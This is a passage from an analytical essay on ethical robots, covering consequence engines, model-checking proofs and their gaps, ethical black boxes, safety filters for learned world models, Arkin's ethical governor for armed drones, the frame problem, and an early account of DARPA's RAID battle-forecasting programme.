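Someone could accept all these formulas and still deny that the robots make moral judgements. The robots calculate with numbers that people chose. People also decided which table was dangerous, and the robots would have protected a human from a bowl of fruit if the researchers had labelled it dangerous. They don't understand what harm is or why it matters, can't ask whether the rule is right in an unusual case, and can't be held to account for the result.

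Winfield concedes most of this. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he calls his robot an "ethical zombie", which has to follow the harm-minimising rules in its code and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. In a later talk, Winfield (2025) still describes the ethical rule as "hard-wired". But he thinks that the robot does more than a machine that is merely safe. He uses a scheme by the philosopher James Moor, which has four levels:

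- ethical impact agents, which include any machine whose use has good or bad effects, such as a knife;
- implicit ethical agents, which their designers have made to avoid harm, such as a blunt plastic knife or a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it;
- explicit ethical agents, which can reason about ethics;
- full ethical agents, which can make moral judgements and justify them, as adults of sound mind can.

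Winfield places his robot on the third level because it simulates the consequences of its possible actions and applies ethical rules to choose between them. He sees a huge gap between the third and fourth levels, and thinks it may be just as well that no machine has reached the fourth.

Winfield also asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the robot was ethical. She answered that it was, in a limited sense, because almost any plausible moral theory gives some weight to the consequences of an action, even if it does not hold that only consequences matter. The robot can therefore take account of one kind of moral consideration, but this does not mean it can choose the right action all things considered. When a sceptical writer for the electronics magazine Elektor objected that nobody could write a response to every situation in advance, Winfield replied, in Elektor's *ethical robots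 and robot ethics*, that the team had not tried to. They had hard-coded only the robot's "choice of how to behave given several alternatives", and the simulation dealt with the situations.

Reilly-Cooper's defence is persuasive, partly because she claims little. A consequence engine can take account of things that a designer can express as a predicted outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield think this covers more than it might seem to, and give the example of a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. The Andersons proposed that if she refuses, the robot should accept her decision as long as both the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are below a set threshold. The engine could apply that rule using figures from a health worker. But the rule makes the patient's right to refuse depend on how much is at stake. A nurse would normally respect a competent patient's refusal of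 even an important medicine, because the decision is the patient's.

Winfield's claim that the robot reasons about ethics is harder to accept. The aggressive robot in the shell game also simulates the consequences of its actions and uses a rule to choose between them. If the ethical robot reasons about ethics, then the aggressive one does too, but does it badly. It seems more accurate to say that both robots reason about where people will end up, and that the ethics is in a line of code that a person wrote. Vanderelst and Winfield come close to this view when they write that robots are tools and that responsibility always lies with humans.

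This need not count against using such a robot. If people have thought about a situation and agree on what should happen, a machine that reliably does it is useful, even if it does not understand why. The difficulty arises in situations they have not thought about. When the NAO robot let the faster human reach the danger, it was not following anyone's moral judgement, since its designers would have saved that human first. The outcome followed from adding two scores, and the designers discovered it only by running the experiment.

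## Checking and recording the robot's decisions

Vanderelst and Winfield had to test their robot with two humans to learn that it would save the wrong person. Tests cover only the cases somebody thinks to try. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher had been working on ways to check every case a program could meet. In 2015 they and Winfield applied these methods to the part of the robot that chooses an action.

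### How a model checker works

A model checker is a program that examines every state another program can reach, where a state is a complete description of the system at one moment. For a robot on a small board, a state might list the squares where the robot and each human stand. From the starting state, the checker works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, until it finds no new ones. In each state it tests a property that an engineer has written in logic, such as "no human is in the hole". If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure, which help the engineer find the fault. If the checker finds no failure, the property holds for every possible run.

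A hundred successful trials could not establish that. But the checker can finish only if the number of states is finite and fairly small. The result also applies only to the system as the engineers described it to the checker, so if they left out slippery floors, the proof does not cover them.

### Two rules and a filter

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the 2014 engine for Agent JPF, a checker that runs Java programs through all their possible executions. Their engine has two rules. The first runs the simulator on each available action and attaches the predicted outcomes to it, such as "human falls into hole" or "robot collides". The second filters the actions by considering the actors in order of priority, starting with humans. It adds up how severe each action's outcomes are for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest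 total, then does the same for the robot with the actions that are left. The robot's ordinary controller picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the four-action example, the filter keeps only "ahead right", as the 2014 rule did. The filter improves on that rule when two rescues are equally good for the human but one destroys the robot, because it removes that one, while the 2014 rule would pass both to the controller.

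The robots in the 2014 experiment ran neither version, because their program added up potential functions. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine is closer to the published description than to that program. The engine they verified was therefore similar, but not identical, to the one that steered the robots.

### The hole on a five-by-five grid

A real floor has infinitely many positions, so the researchers replaced it with a grid of 5 by 5 squares and put the hole in the central square. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

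The researchers could prove that the robot always reached its goal, but not that no human ever fell. In some states the hole lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall, and the robot could not reach her in one straight move without falling in itself. The checker did confirm a narrower result, that a human never fell if she was in danger and the robot had a safe path to her. To check this, the researchers had the program record when each condition was true, without letting these records affect the robot's behaviour.

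This held for both humans, which is surprising, since a robot that can reach only one of two people in danger should sometimes fail to save the other. The robot never had to choose between them, because whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between it and the second human. It had no safe path to her, so the property did not require the robot to save her. The researchers call this an artefact of the set-up. The robot could not tell that the humans were in danger until they had moved, and its first move always took it to the same far corner.

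They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875, a figure that is exact only for the model's grid. At least one human was therefore always safe, and both were safe about 28 per cent of the time. The real robot in 2014 had saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to their much cruder simulated world, in which the robot could cross the whole arena in one step.

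### Checking the choice on its own

The researchers also checked the engine without any floor. A test program offered it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The checker tried them all and confirmed that the engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do so too. It also confirmed that the engine selected an action predicted to drop the robot into the hole only if every alternative was predicted to do the same or to hurt a human.

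This result does not depend on how people or robots move, because the test program supplied every possible prediction, including absurd ones. It confirms the designers' intended order of priorities, even where that order is awkward. The engine ranks bumping into a human as worse than letting the robot fall into the hole, and the researchers' language could not express an exception.

### Why the 2019 robot has no single score

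Bremner and colleagues concluded from the 2015 study that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical reasoning buried in a larger Python program. They therefore wrote the 2019 decision module in a style called beliefs, desires and intentions, in which a program stores information about the world as a list of beliefs and acts through rules that refer to them. The module's beliefs include "task 1 is available" and "danger is close". Its main rules pick the available task that beats all others. Software automatically translates these rules into Java for Agent JPF, whereas in 2015 people had rewritten the engine by hand.

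One reason to give up the single score was to keep the number of states small. A score can take practically any value, and a checker might have to explore each value separately. A comparison between two tasks on one measure has only three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Comparing two tasks on the three measures that stand for Asimov's laws therefore gives 27 combinations. The other reason was that people can follow "task 2 leaves the human closer to danger" more easily than a difference between two totals.

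Bremner and colleagues checked three properties, one for each law:

- The chosen task never leaves the human in more danger than another task would.
- If the chosen task leaves the robot further from an objective that a human ordered, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
- If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would have been worse for the human or for the order.

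| Test | States explored | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, any inputs | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, any inputs | Unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| Three tasks, consistent inputs only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Three tasks form three pairs, so the 27 combinations become 19,683, not counting the other measures. Many of these are circular, with each task losing to another, and the module then chooses none. A further property, that the module always chooses a task, therefore failed immediately. When the researchers limited the inputs to consistent orderings, all the properties passed. They argue informally that real distances behave this way, but note that such assumptions are not guaranteed to hold.

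### Gaps in the 2019 proof

Bremner and colleagues consider checking three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue run the module chose among five. The result probably holds for five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not verify that case.

The proof also doesn't cover the code that makes the comparisons. The checker supplied every possible answer to "which task leaves the human further from danger?" without running the code that calculates it. The proof would therefore have succeeded even if that code had contained the reversed inequalities printed in the manuscript.

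Somebody also has to write the properties correctly. The manuscript's formulas for the first and third laws do not match the explanations beside them. As printed, the first formula means that the chosen task is never the better one for the human. All three formulas also refer to a belief called "current plan", although the module's rules create one called "current task". A checker passes any "if, then" property whose condition never comes true, so if the real input had this mismatch, a pass would prove nothing. These errors are probably only in the manuscript, and the researchers have published their code, so others can check.

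The evidence from real robots is much thinner. The paper reports five experiments, each as a single demonstration trial that the researchers describe as representative of several, without giving the number of trials or a success rate. In the rescue, the simulated walking times were inaccurate and the robot reached the human from the side, though still in time. With the extra rule favouring a long wait at the interception point, the robot stood on the human's path as planned, but much closer to the danger.

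### A correct choice from a wrong prediction

Both studies prove that the robot chooses correctly given its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. When the hole is missing from the robot's map, the engine allows actions that let the human fall in. The property from 2015 still holds, because the engine never selects an action that it *predicted* would put her in the hole.

This limit is deliberate. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes the method behind both studies. The method treats everything outside the decision-maker as incoming perceptions and tries every combination of them. Engineers who also try to model the real world end up with assumptions deep inside the model, where users cannot see them. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and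 claim only that it acts "for the right reasons".

The proof also doesn't show that the rules are good. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program for a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People could leave only if they could see, so the house had to turn on the lights. But the designers had given lights a small negative value for the electricity they use, which made them a bad means to a good end. The program applied the principle correctly and did not evacuate the house. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking scenarios in which people agree on the answer, such as "always evacuate in a fire".

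### The ethical black box

If a verified robot still hurts someone, investigators need to know whether the fault lay in the map, the simulation or the rules. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, of the University of Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning as well as sensor data. How much to record, how often, and how to protect the privacy of the people recorded were still open questions.

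The 2019 robot keeps a timestamped log of everyone's position, the candidate actions and their results on each measure, the module's beliefs, the rule it applied and the outcome of every comparison. Bremner and colleagues reconstructed the decisions in their experiments directly from these logs. When a human had ordered the robot to the dangerous object and was walking there too, the robot rated the interception points as too far from its ordered destination, but chose one because the human's safety came first. If the robot had logged only a single score for each action, the log would have shown that the chosen point scored higher but not why.

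An investigator can also use the log to find bad predictions, by comparing where the simulation predicted the human would go with where she went. This works only for the action the robot took, because nobody can tell from the log whether a rejected action would have turned out as badly as predicted.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for data recorders in social robots, to help investigate accidents and near misses. Access to the recorded data matters as much as its format, and Bremner and colleagues complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles let only their own experts see it.

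### Monitoring the predictions

A log helps after an accident, while a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that engineers have proved, in their model, will keep a safe distance from other vehicles. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the monitor brings the first vehicle to a safe stop. Stopping suits a car on a quiet road better than a robot that needs to act to keep a person from walking into a hole.

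Monitoring may be the only option for a robot that sees through a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes proving such a network's outputs correct as infeasible, because the network is too complex and the sensors and surroundings are too hard to model. The paper instead presents a method that calculates what the rest of the system needs from the network and checks whether the network provides it as the system runs.

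Recent research applies the same idea to learned world models, using safety filters. A safety filter estimates how close the robot would come to failure after an action even if it did its best from then on, and substitutes a backup action if the estimate is too low. It can therefore catch an action that looks harmless but leaves only bad options afterwards, which the 2015 engine could not. However, the estimate depends on the world model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a model trained only on movements straight ahead or to the left classed positions as unsafe if escaping from them required a right turn.

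A model can also fail to predict a danger that was missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model of a simulated car on data that never showed the car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. They therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. They set the threshold for disagreement so that the filter correctly classifies familiar situations at a guaranteed rate. Safety depends on how often the filter detects unfamiliar situations, and they have no guarantee for that rate.

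Predictors can also agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and disagreement between the predictors stayed low. The paper's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. It uses recent errors to calculate a radius around the next prediction and judges the action by the worst case within that radius. On the slippery patch, this filter steered the car away early, while the earlier filters let it hit an obstacle. The paper also reports fewer failures on a real robot.

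Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With a probability that the designer chooses, the share of such steps is at most

*α + β + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)*

where *α* is the target rate of misses, *β* is a tolerance allowed in calibration, *λ* is the speed at which the filter adapts and *T* is the number of steps. For example, if *α* is 0.1, *β* and *λ* are 0.05 and the run lasts 200 steps, the limit is about 25 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it counts errors, not injuries. The filter learns of an error only after acting, and only for the action it took. This narrows the gap between prediction and reality, but does not close it.

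Other recent designs change the part that judges actions. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), a separate module of written moral rules blocks unacceptable actions, and a human adviser can correct it. The module takes its facts from observations, so a proof about its rules would have the same limit as the Bristol and Liverpool proofs. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) cites the consequence engines as forerunners but replaces the simulation with a language model that reads a description of the task. The model missed about a third of the descriptions that should have raised an alarm (419 of 1,285). The paper describes the framework as verifiable but reports no formal check of it, and tests it only in simulated scenarios.

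*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that machines learn world models that engineers can analyse formally and whose error is measured. A proof about the robot's choice could then account for how wrong its predictions might be. The paper cites early results suggesting that this is feasible, but presents it as a vision for future research.

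## Simulated outcomes compared with fixed rules

A consequence engine applies its rules to predicted outcomes, while most earlier designs for ethical machines apply theirs to facts about the present. The best known of these earlier designs is the ethical governor for armed robots, which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They described a working prototype in 2009, five years before the Bristol group's first experiment.

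### How the ethical governor decides

The governor sits between a robot's controller and its weapons, so every attack must pass through it. Arkin borrowed the name from James Watt's device for keeping steam engines within safe limits. The governor's prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Its obligations state which targets the robot must attack. Each mission has its own rules of engagement, but changing a rule taken from the laws of war requires special two-key permission.

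When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns the sensor data, the mission map and the proposed attack into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it tells friendly forces to take prisoners.
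4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack even though no rule forbids it.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the damage acceptably low, and blocks the attack if there are none.

Arkin's group tested its rule-based governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. It would have needed a different rule to protect the same funeral in an open field.

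The fifth step deals with proportionality, the requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point that would destroy the target. It discards the points that break a prohibition, estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties on all sides for the rest, and keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, the program tries a less effective weapon.

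In the prototype, a 500 lb bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy. It damaged buildings within 500 ft and endangered civilians within 2,000 ft. A Hellfire missile endangered civilians only within 20 ft but had a 20 per cent chance of success. Arkin's group invented these figures for the test. In the second scenario, a convoy was close to a hospital and a full apartment building, and a taxi was parked to the south. The governor found a release point from which the bomb would damage neither building, and approved the attack although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. Arkin's group does not explain how the program counted the residents of the apartment building. At 600 ft from the explosion, the building would count as undamaged, but people standing outside it would be well within the danger radius.

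This step is already close to a consequence engine, since it lists candidate actions, estimates the outcome of each and picks the best. But it predicts outcomes only by drawing circles on a map of where everyone is now. If the bomb took 30 s to fall, a person walking at 1.4 m/s would be 42 m from their mapped position when it landed. The step also considers only immediate attacks. In two minutes, a convoy driving at 40 km/h would be 1.3 km further on, more than twice the bomb's danger radius. A consequence engine could include "wait two minutes" in its list and simulate where the convoy and the taxi were likely to be by then.

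In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Vivek Nallur (2020) doubts that any known ethical governor could judge whether an attack is proportional, and considers the principle too hard to turn into constraints. Arkin's governor does give an answer, but it looks that answer up in a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. The table permits no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and any amount at the highest. Nallur is right that the program doesn't make this judgement, because people decided how important the target was, and how much harm that importance would justify, before the drone took off.

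It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it.

### What simulation adds to a list of rules

In the hole scenario, a robot that obeyed only prohibitions could stand still and let the human fall. A designer could add an obligation to block anyone who is about to fall, and rank it above the rule against collisions. To meet that obligation, the robot would have to predict who will fall. It could do this with a very small simulation, such as a line of code that extends the person's path and checks whether it crosses the hole.

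Arkin's governor does not predict what will happen if the robot does nothing. Its obligations require action, but only against listed targets.

Simulation also represents space and time in more detail. The governor represents closeness to a landmark as a single true-or-false statement, so someone must decide beforehand that closeness matters and how close is too close. A simulator stores positions and speeds, which a program can use to work out who stands between whom, who will arrive first, or whether one robot's turn will push another into a wall, without anyone having listed these relations.

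Simulating outcomes helps in situations the designers did not foresee. Nallur points out that the designer of a rule-based governor has to decide in advance which rules to include, and that the robot will struggle when those rules don't cover a situation. A rule about outcomes, such as "no human in the hole", covers every way a person might end up there. It does not cover other kinds of harm, though, so the designers still have to list what counts as harm.

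Vanderelst and Winfield add that an engine can judge an abstract goal by simulating the movements it would require. For example, no rule forbids delivering a package to room 221, but a simulation might show that the robot would have to push through a crowd to get there. They propose adding simulation to logic-based methods rather than replacing them, because they think the field is too young to dismiss any approach.

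### What a rule can do without a simulation

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus describe a shirt packed in a locked suitcase. The airline loses the suitcase, which turns up three days later in another city, battered but still locked. Anyone can conclude that the shirt is still inside. A rule that objects stay inside closed containers is enough, whereas a simulation would need to know everything that happened to the suitcase on the way. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, conclude that simulation works best when four conditions hold:

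- the task is to predict something;
- the information is complete;
- there is a good theory of how the things involved behave;
- the range of sizes and times is moderate.

The Bristol arenas came close to meeting all four conditions, but a hospital or a battlefield would usually not meet the second and third. A rule can work with less information. The governor can apply "do not attack hospitals" without knowing how many patients are inside, while an engine that estimated casualties would need that number.

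A common way to deal with missing information is to run many simulations with different guesses and count how often each outcome occurs. Davis and Marcus warn that this can miss rare but serious events. They imagine a person standing under a scaffold with a tool precariously balanced on it. If the tool has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the person, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it misses in all of a hundred random simulations, and the robot may then classify the spot as safe. The 2014 engine ran one simulation per action, without sampling.

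Some kinds of harm do not show up in a simulation of movement. Dennis and Fisher cite risks to people's autonomy and to privacy within small groups such as families and health workers. For example, a simulation of people's positions and speeds would not show the harm done when a care robot mentions a patient's diagnosis in front of a visitor.

Vanderelst and Winfield also support simulation by claiming that human thinking relies more on mental simulation than on rules for manipulating symbols. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2015) dispute this for reasoning about physical things. They argue that people make large, systematic errors that an accurate "physics engine in the head" would not make, and that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason. Even if they are right, engineers do not have to copy human thinking.

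In Robohub, Winfield argues that consequences are a practical basis for a robot's ethics because a machine can estimate them, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot based on duties. But judging by Arkin's governor, writing a duty as a line of logic is fairly easy, and the hard part is establishing whether the facts it depends on are true.

### The frame problem

The frame problem arose from early work on programs that reasoned by logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to decide what to do by proving that a strategy would achieve its goal. To prove anything about the world after an action, such a program needs statements of what the action leaves unchanged, such as that a blue block stays blue when the robot moves it. It can't assume that blue things always stay blue, because the robot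 might paint one. With 100 properties and 50 types of action, it could need 5,000 statements, most of them saying that a type of action leaves a property unchanged.

Dennett used the term "frame problem" broadly, for the problem of finding the few relevant facts among everything a reasoner knows, quickly enough to act on them. In *Cognitive Wheels*, he tells a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the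 bomb goes off while it sits outside the room listing thousands of effects to ignore.

A simulator would have saved R1, because in a simulated room the bomb moves with the wagon it rests on, and nobody has to write a statement about bombs and wagons. Stored values such as the wall colour stay the same unless the program changes them, so the robot does not have to prove that an action left them unchanged.

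Davis and Marcus nevertheless argue that simulators have the frame problem to much the same extent. In their example, two towers of blocks stand well apart, and somebody drops a block on one of them. The other obviously will not move, but a physics engine still recalculates the forces in both towers at every tiny time step. They accept that a program can sometimes recognise the repetition and reuse earlier results, but expect this to become difficult in complicated scenes. This seems less serious than the fault in the logical approach, because the recalculation wastes time without giving a wrong answer. The corridor robot, whose simulator is 600 times faster than real time, would easily have time for it, but a robot in a street with thousands of moving objects might not.

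Somebody still has to decide what to put into the simulator, so it does not solve the broader problem. If the simulated room contains the bomb only as a heavy box, with no fuse, the simulation will show the battery safely outside and R1 will pull out the wagon. If the designers include everything, the simulator will spend its time on details like those that delayed R1D1. Davis and Marcus give the example of pouring lemonade at a picnic in the middle of a country fair. A person who sets up a simulation of the lemonade leaves out the Ferris wheel by hand, and Davis and Marcus find it hard to see how simulation itself could make that choice. The corridor robot's designers made a similar choice when they set its area of attention, which worked because they knew how slowly the other robots moved.

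The designers also have to decide which results matter. A simulation of the wagon calculates the position of every object in the room. The designers must program the evaluator to treat a bomb next to a battery as bad and to ignore how many times the wheels turn.

Dennett suggests a more modest aim, a robot that would be surprised to find that somebody had glued a glass to the shelf. To be surprised, a robot must have expected something else. A robot with a consequence engine has predicted the outcome of each action it takes, and can compare that prediction with what its sensors report. The rules in Arkin's governor don't predict what the scene will look like after an attack, so nothing that happens afterwards can contradict them. But a robot can learn from a surprise only that its model was wrong, not what the designers left out.

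### The law of war as a test

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the anticipated military advantage. Most states have joined it, but the United States has not. To apply the ban, a robot would have to predict an attack's effects. The Protocol also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. These duties involve comparing alternatives by their predicted harm, as a consequence engine does.

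Other parts of the law depend on facts of a different kind:

| Legal question | What would answer it | Can a physics simulation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person a fighter or a civilian? | The person's role and conduct | No |
| Has this soldier surrendered? | What a gesture means | No |
| Is this a hospital, and is the enemy fighting from it? | Records and intelligence | No |
| How many civilians would this attack hurt? | Where people will be, and the effects of the weapon | Yes, if the robot knows who is there |
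| Would another weapon or moment hurt fewer? | The same facts for each alternative | Yes |
| Is the harm excessive? | The expected harm, the expected advantage and a judgement between them | Mainly with the expected harm |

Suppose two soldiers walk towards a robot along the same line at the same speed. One has his hands up to surrender, and the other is about to throw a grenade. A simulator that predicts movement from position and speed gives the same path for both, but the law forbids shooting the first and usually permits shooting the second. Arkin's governor does better because it has a rule for soldiers who have surrendered, but it can apply the rule only after another part of the system has recognised the surrender. Simulating what each soldier might be trying to do could provide some evidence of intent, but an enemy could fake the movements.

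Some rules also hold whatever the outcome. The law forbids killing a captured soldier even if a simulation correctly predicts that doing so would save several lives because he is likely to escape and fight again. A robot that only minimised predicted deaths would shoot him, while Arkin's governor would stop it if it had the right rule and had identified the man as a prisoner. Improving the simulation would not help, because the rule does not depend on a prediction.

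Fixed rules can oversimplify the law. Under the governor's rule on hospitals, they may never be the object of attack. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, normally after a warning goes unheeded. Leaving out this exception makes the robot more cautious, but leaving out an exception to an obligation to attack would make it less cautious.

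### Constitutions for robots

Developers of robots that run on language models have returned to written rules, now in ordinary sentences. In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots and checked them against a "robot constitution". Some of the constitution's rules drew on Asimov's laws, and others excluded tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects.

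In 2025, Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise dangerous or undesirable actions. The researchers generated many of the test situations from photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They also had a program write constitutions, or sets of rules, from such data and revise them to handle difficult cases. With the best of these constitutions, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people.

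A constitution partly addresses Nallur's objection about unforeseen situations. Arkin's governor can use only statements that its engineers defined in advance, while a language model can apply "do not hurt anyone" to a scene containing objects that nobody listed. But the governor always gives the same output for the same facts, and engineers can check its logic, whereas a language model may apply the same sentence differently after a small change in the wording of its input.

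A model that applies a constitution also has to predict outcomes. To apply a rule against hurting people, it must predict what the robot's movement will do, but it doesn't produce a simulated path that an engineer could inspect. Google DeepMind's video simulator, by contrast, showed a robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors before the real robot did the same thing. A robot could generate such a video for each action and have a language model check it against a constitution. This would combine written rules with an inspectable prediction, but it would be subject to the errors of both models.

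### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here compared simulation with written rules on the same task. The baseline in the corridor study was a robot that only reacted to obstacles at close range. Arkin's group showed what their governor did in its scenarios but did not test it against another method. In a survey, Nallur found no agreement on which technique suits which ethical theory, or on how to check that an ethical machine works. Researchers mostly build a dilemma and see whether the machine resolves it as they intended.

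In the Bristol arena, a good set of rules might have done about as well as simulation. With the same tracking data, a robot could follow the rule "if somebody is heading for the hole, drive to a point on their path ahead of them", which is roughly the heuristic that Bremner and colleagues' planner used to propose actions. Simulation should have an advantage in scenes that the rule writers had not seen. A fair test would therefore give both robots the same sensors and computing time, and use scenes designed by someone other than the rule writers. It would count how often each robot let a person come to harm and how often it got in the way of someone who was safe.

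### Combining rules and simulation

Existing designs combine fixed rules with simulated outcomes, but in different orders. Arkin's governor applies its prohibitions first, then estimates the harm of the attacks that remain. The engine that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified in 2015 simulates first, then applies its rules to the predicted outcomes.

It matters whether a robot applies fixed rules before or after simulating outcomes. If the robot in the hole scenario applied "do not collide with a person" before simulating, it would discard the only action that could save the human. But if an armed robot simulated first and minimised deaths, it might choose to kill the prisoner. A robot should therefore apply absolute prohibitions before simulating, and prohibitions whose exceptions depend on the outcome afterwards.

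For an armed robot, a designer could arrange the steps like this:

1. Rule out any target that the robot has not identified with enough certainty, and anyone who has surrendered or is wounded.
2. Simulate the remaining attacks, together with waiting and not attacking at all.
3. Check the predicted scene against rules about places, such as whether the blast will reach a hospital.
4. Compare the predicted harm to civilians, and leave the decision about whether the military advantage justifies it to a person.

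Simulating outcomes would correct two weaknesses of Arkin's governor, which uses a map of the present and considers only immediate attacks. It would not help the robot recognise a surrender, and the comparison in the last step would be only as good as the simulation.

Dennis and Fisher propose a more general design in which an "ethical arbiter" makes decisions using written logic, based on evidence from separate programs that each handle one concern. A simulator could report on safety, while other programs reported on privacy or politeness. As with the Bristol ethical layer, engineers could verify the arbiter on its own. Dennis and Fisher had not built the system when they proposed it, and they did not claim that it solved the problems of ethical reasoning. They left open whether the programs should report the uncertainty in their evidence and the severity of the possible harm. An arbiter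 for an armed robot would need both, because a prediction of two civilian deaths is of little use without an estimate of how wrong it might be.

Nallur describes another approach, a project called HERA, which represents actions and their consequences in a diagram of causes and effects instead of a simulated scene. HERA can apply several ethical theories to the same diagram. The diagram can record whether a harm is a means to the goal or a side effect of reaching it. The law of war depends on this distinction, since it forbids attacking civilians deliberately but not every attack that harms them incidentally. A simulated path shows only that the harm occurs. However, people have to draw HERA's diagrams in advance, and the robot cannot revise them when it meets something new.

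## How well military simulations have predicted combat

To compare attacks by their predicted harm, a robot would have to predict what armed people will do next, including people trying to mislead it. In the 2000s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded two programmes that attempted this during a battle. Both advised a human commander and controlled no weapons.

### RAID and the enemy's next half hour

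The first programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), ran from 2004 to 2008 under Alexander Kott. It dealt only with urban fighting between guerrillas and infantry with a few armoured vehicles. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes software that took in the position, strength and movement of every unit and forecast where the enemy would go and whom they would shoot at over the next 30 minutes. The software included a three-dimensional model of the buildings, down to doors and windows, and figures for the range and lethality of each weapon.

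RAID worked out both sides' moves together, because what the enemy does depends on what the commander does. Each forecast therefore came with a recommended plan for the commander's own troops. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of the problem at 10 to the power of 10,700, so the software could not try every sequence of moves. It used Linguistic Geometry, which applies a few general rules to direct the search towards a small number of promising sequences. A forecast took two minutes on average and never more than five.

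Another part of RAID inferred the emotions and goals of a group of enemy fighters from how they had moved so far, and a separate part looked for deception, such as a feint to draw attention away from the real attack.

DARPA tested RAID in 2005 against experienced soldiers. In each test battle, a commander led 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-man enemy teams in a simulated city district one kilometre square. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy and could do whatever they liked. The commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts who made the same kinds of forecast. The order varied, and the enemy players didn't know which version they were facing and could not tell afterwards. The commander gained points for progress towards the objective and for enemy losses, and lost points for his own side's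 losses and for harm to civilians.

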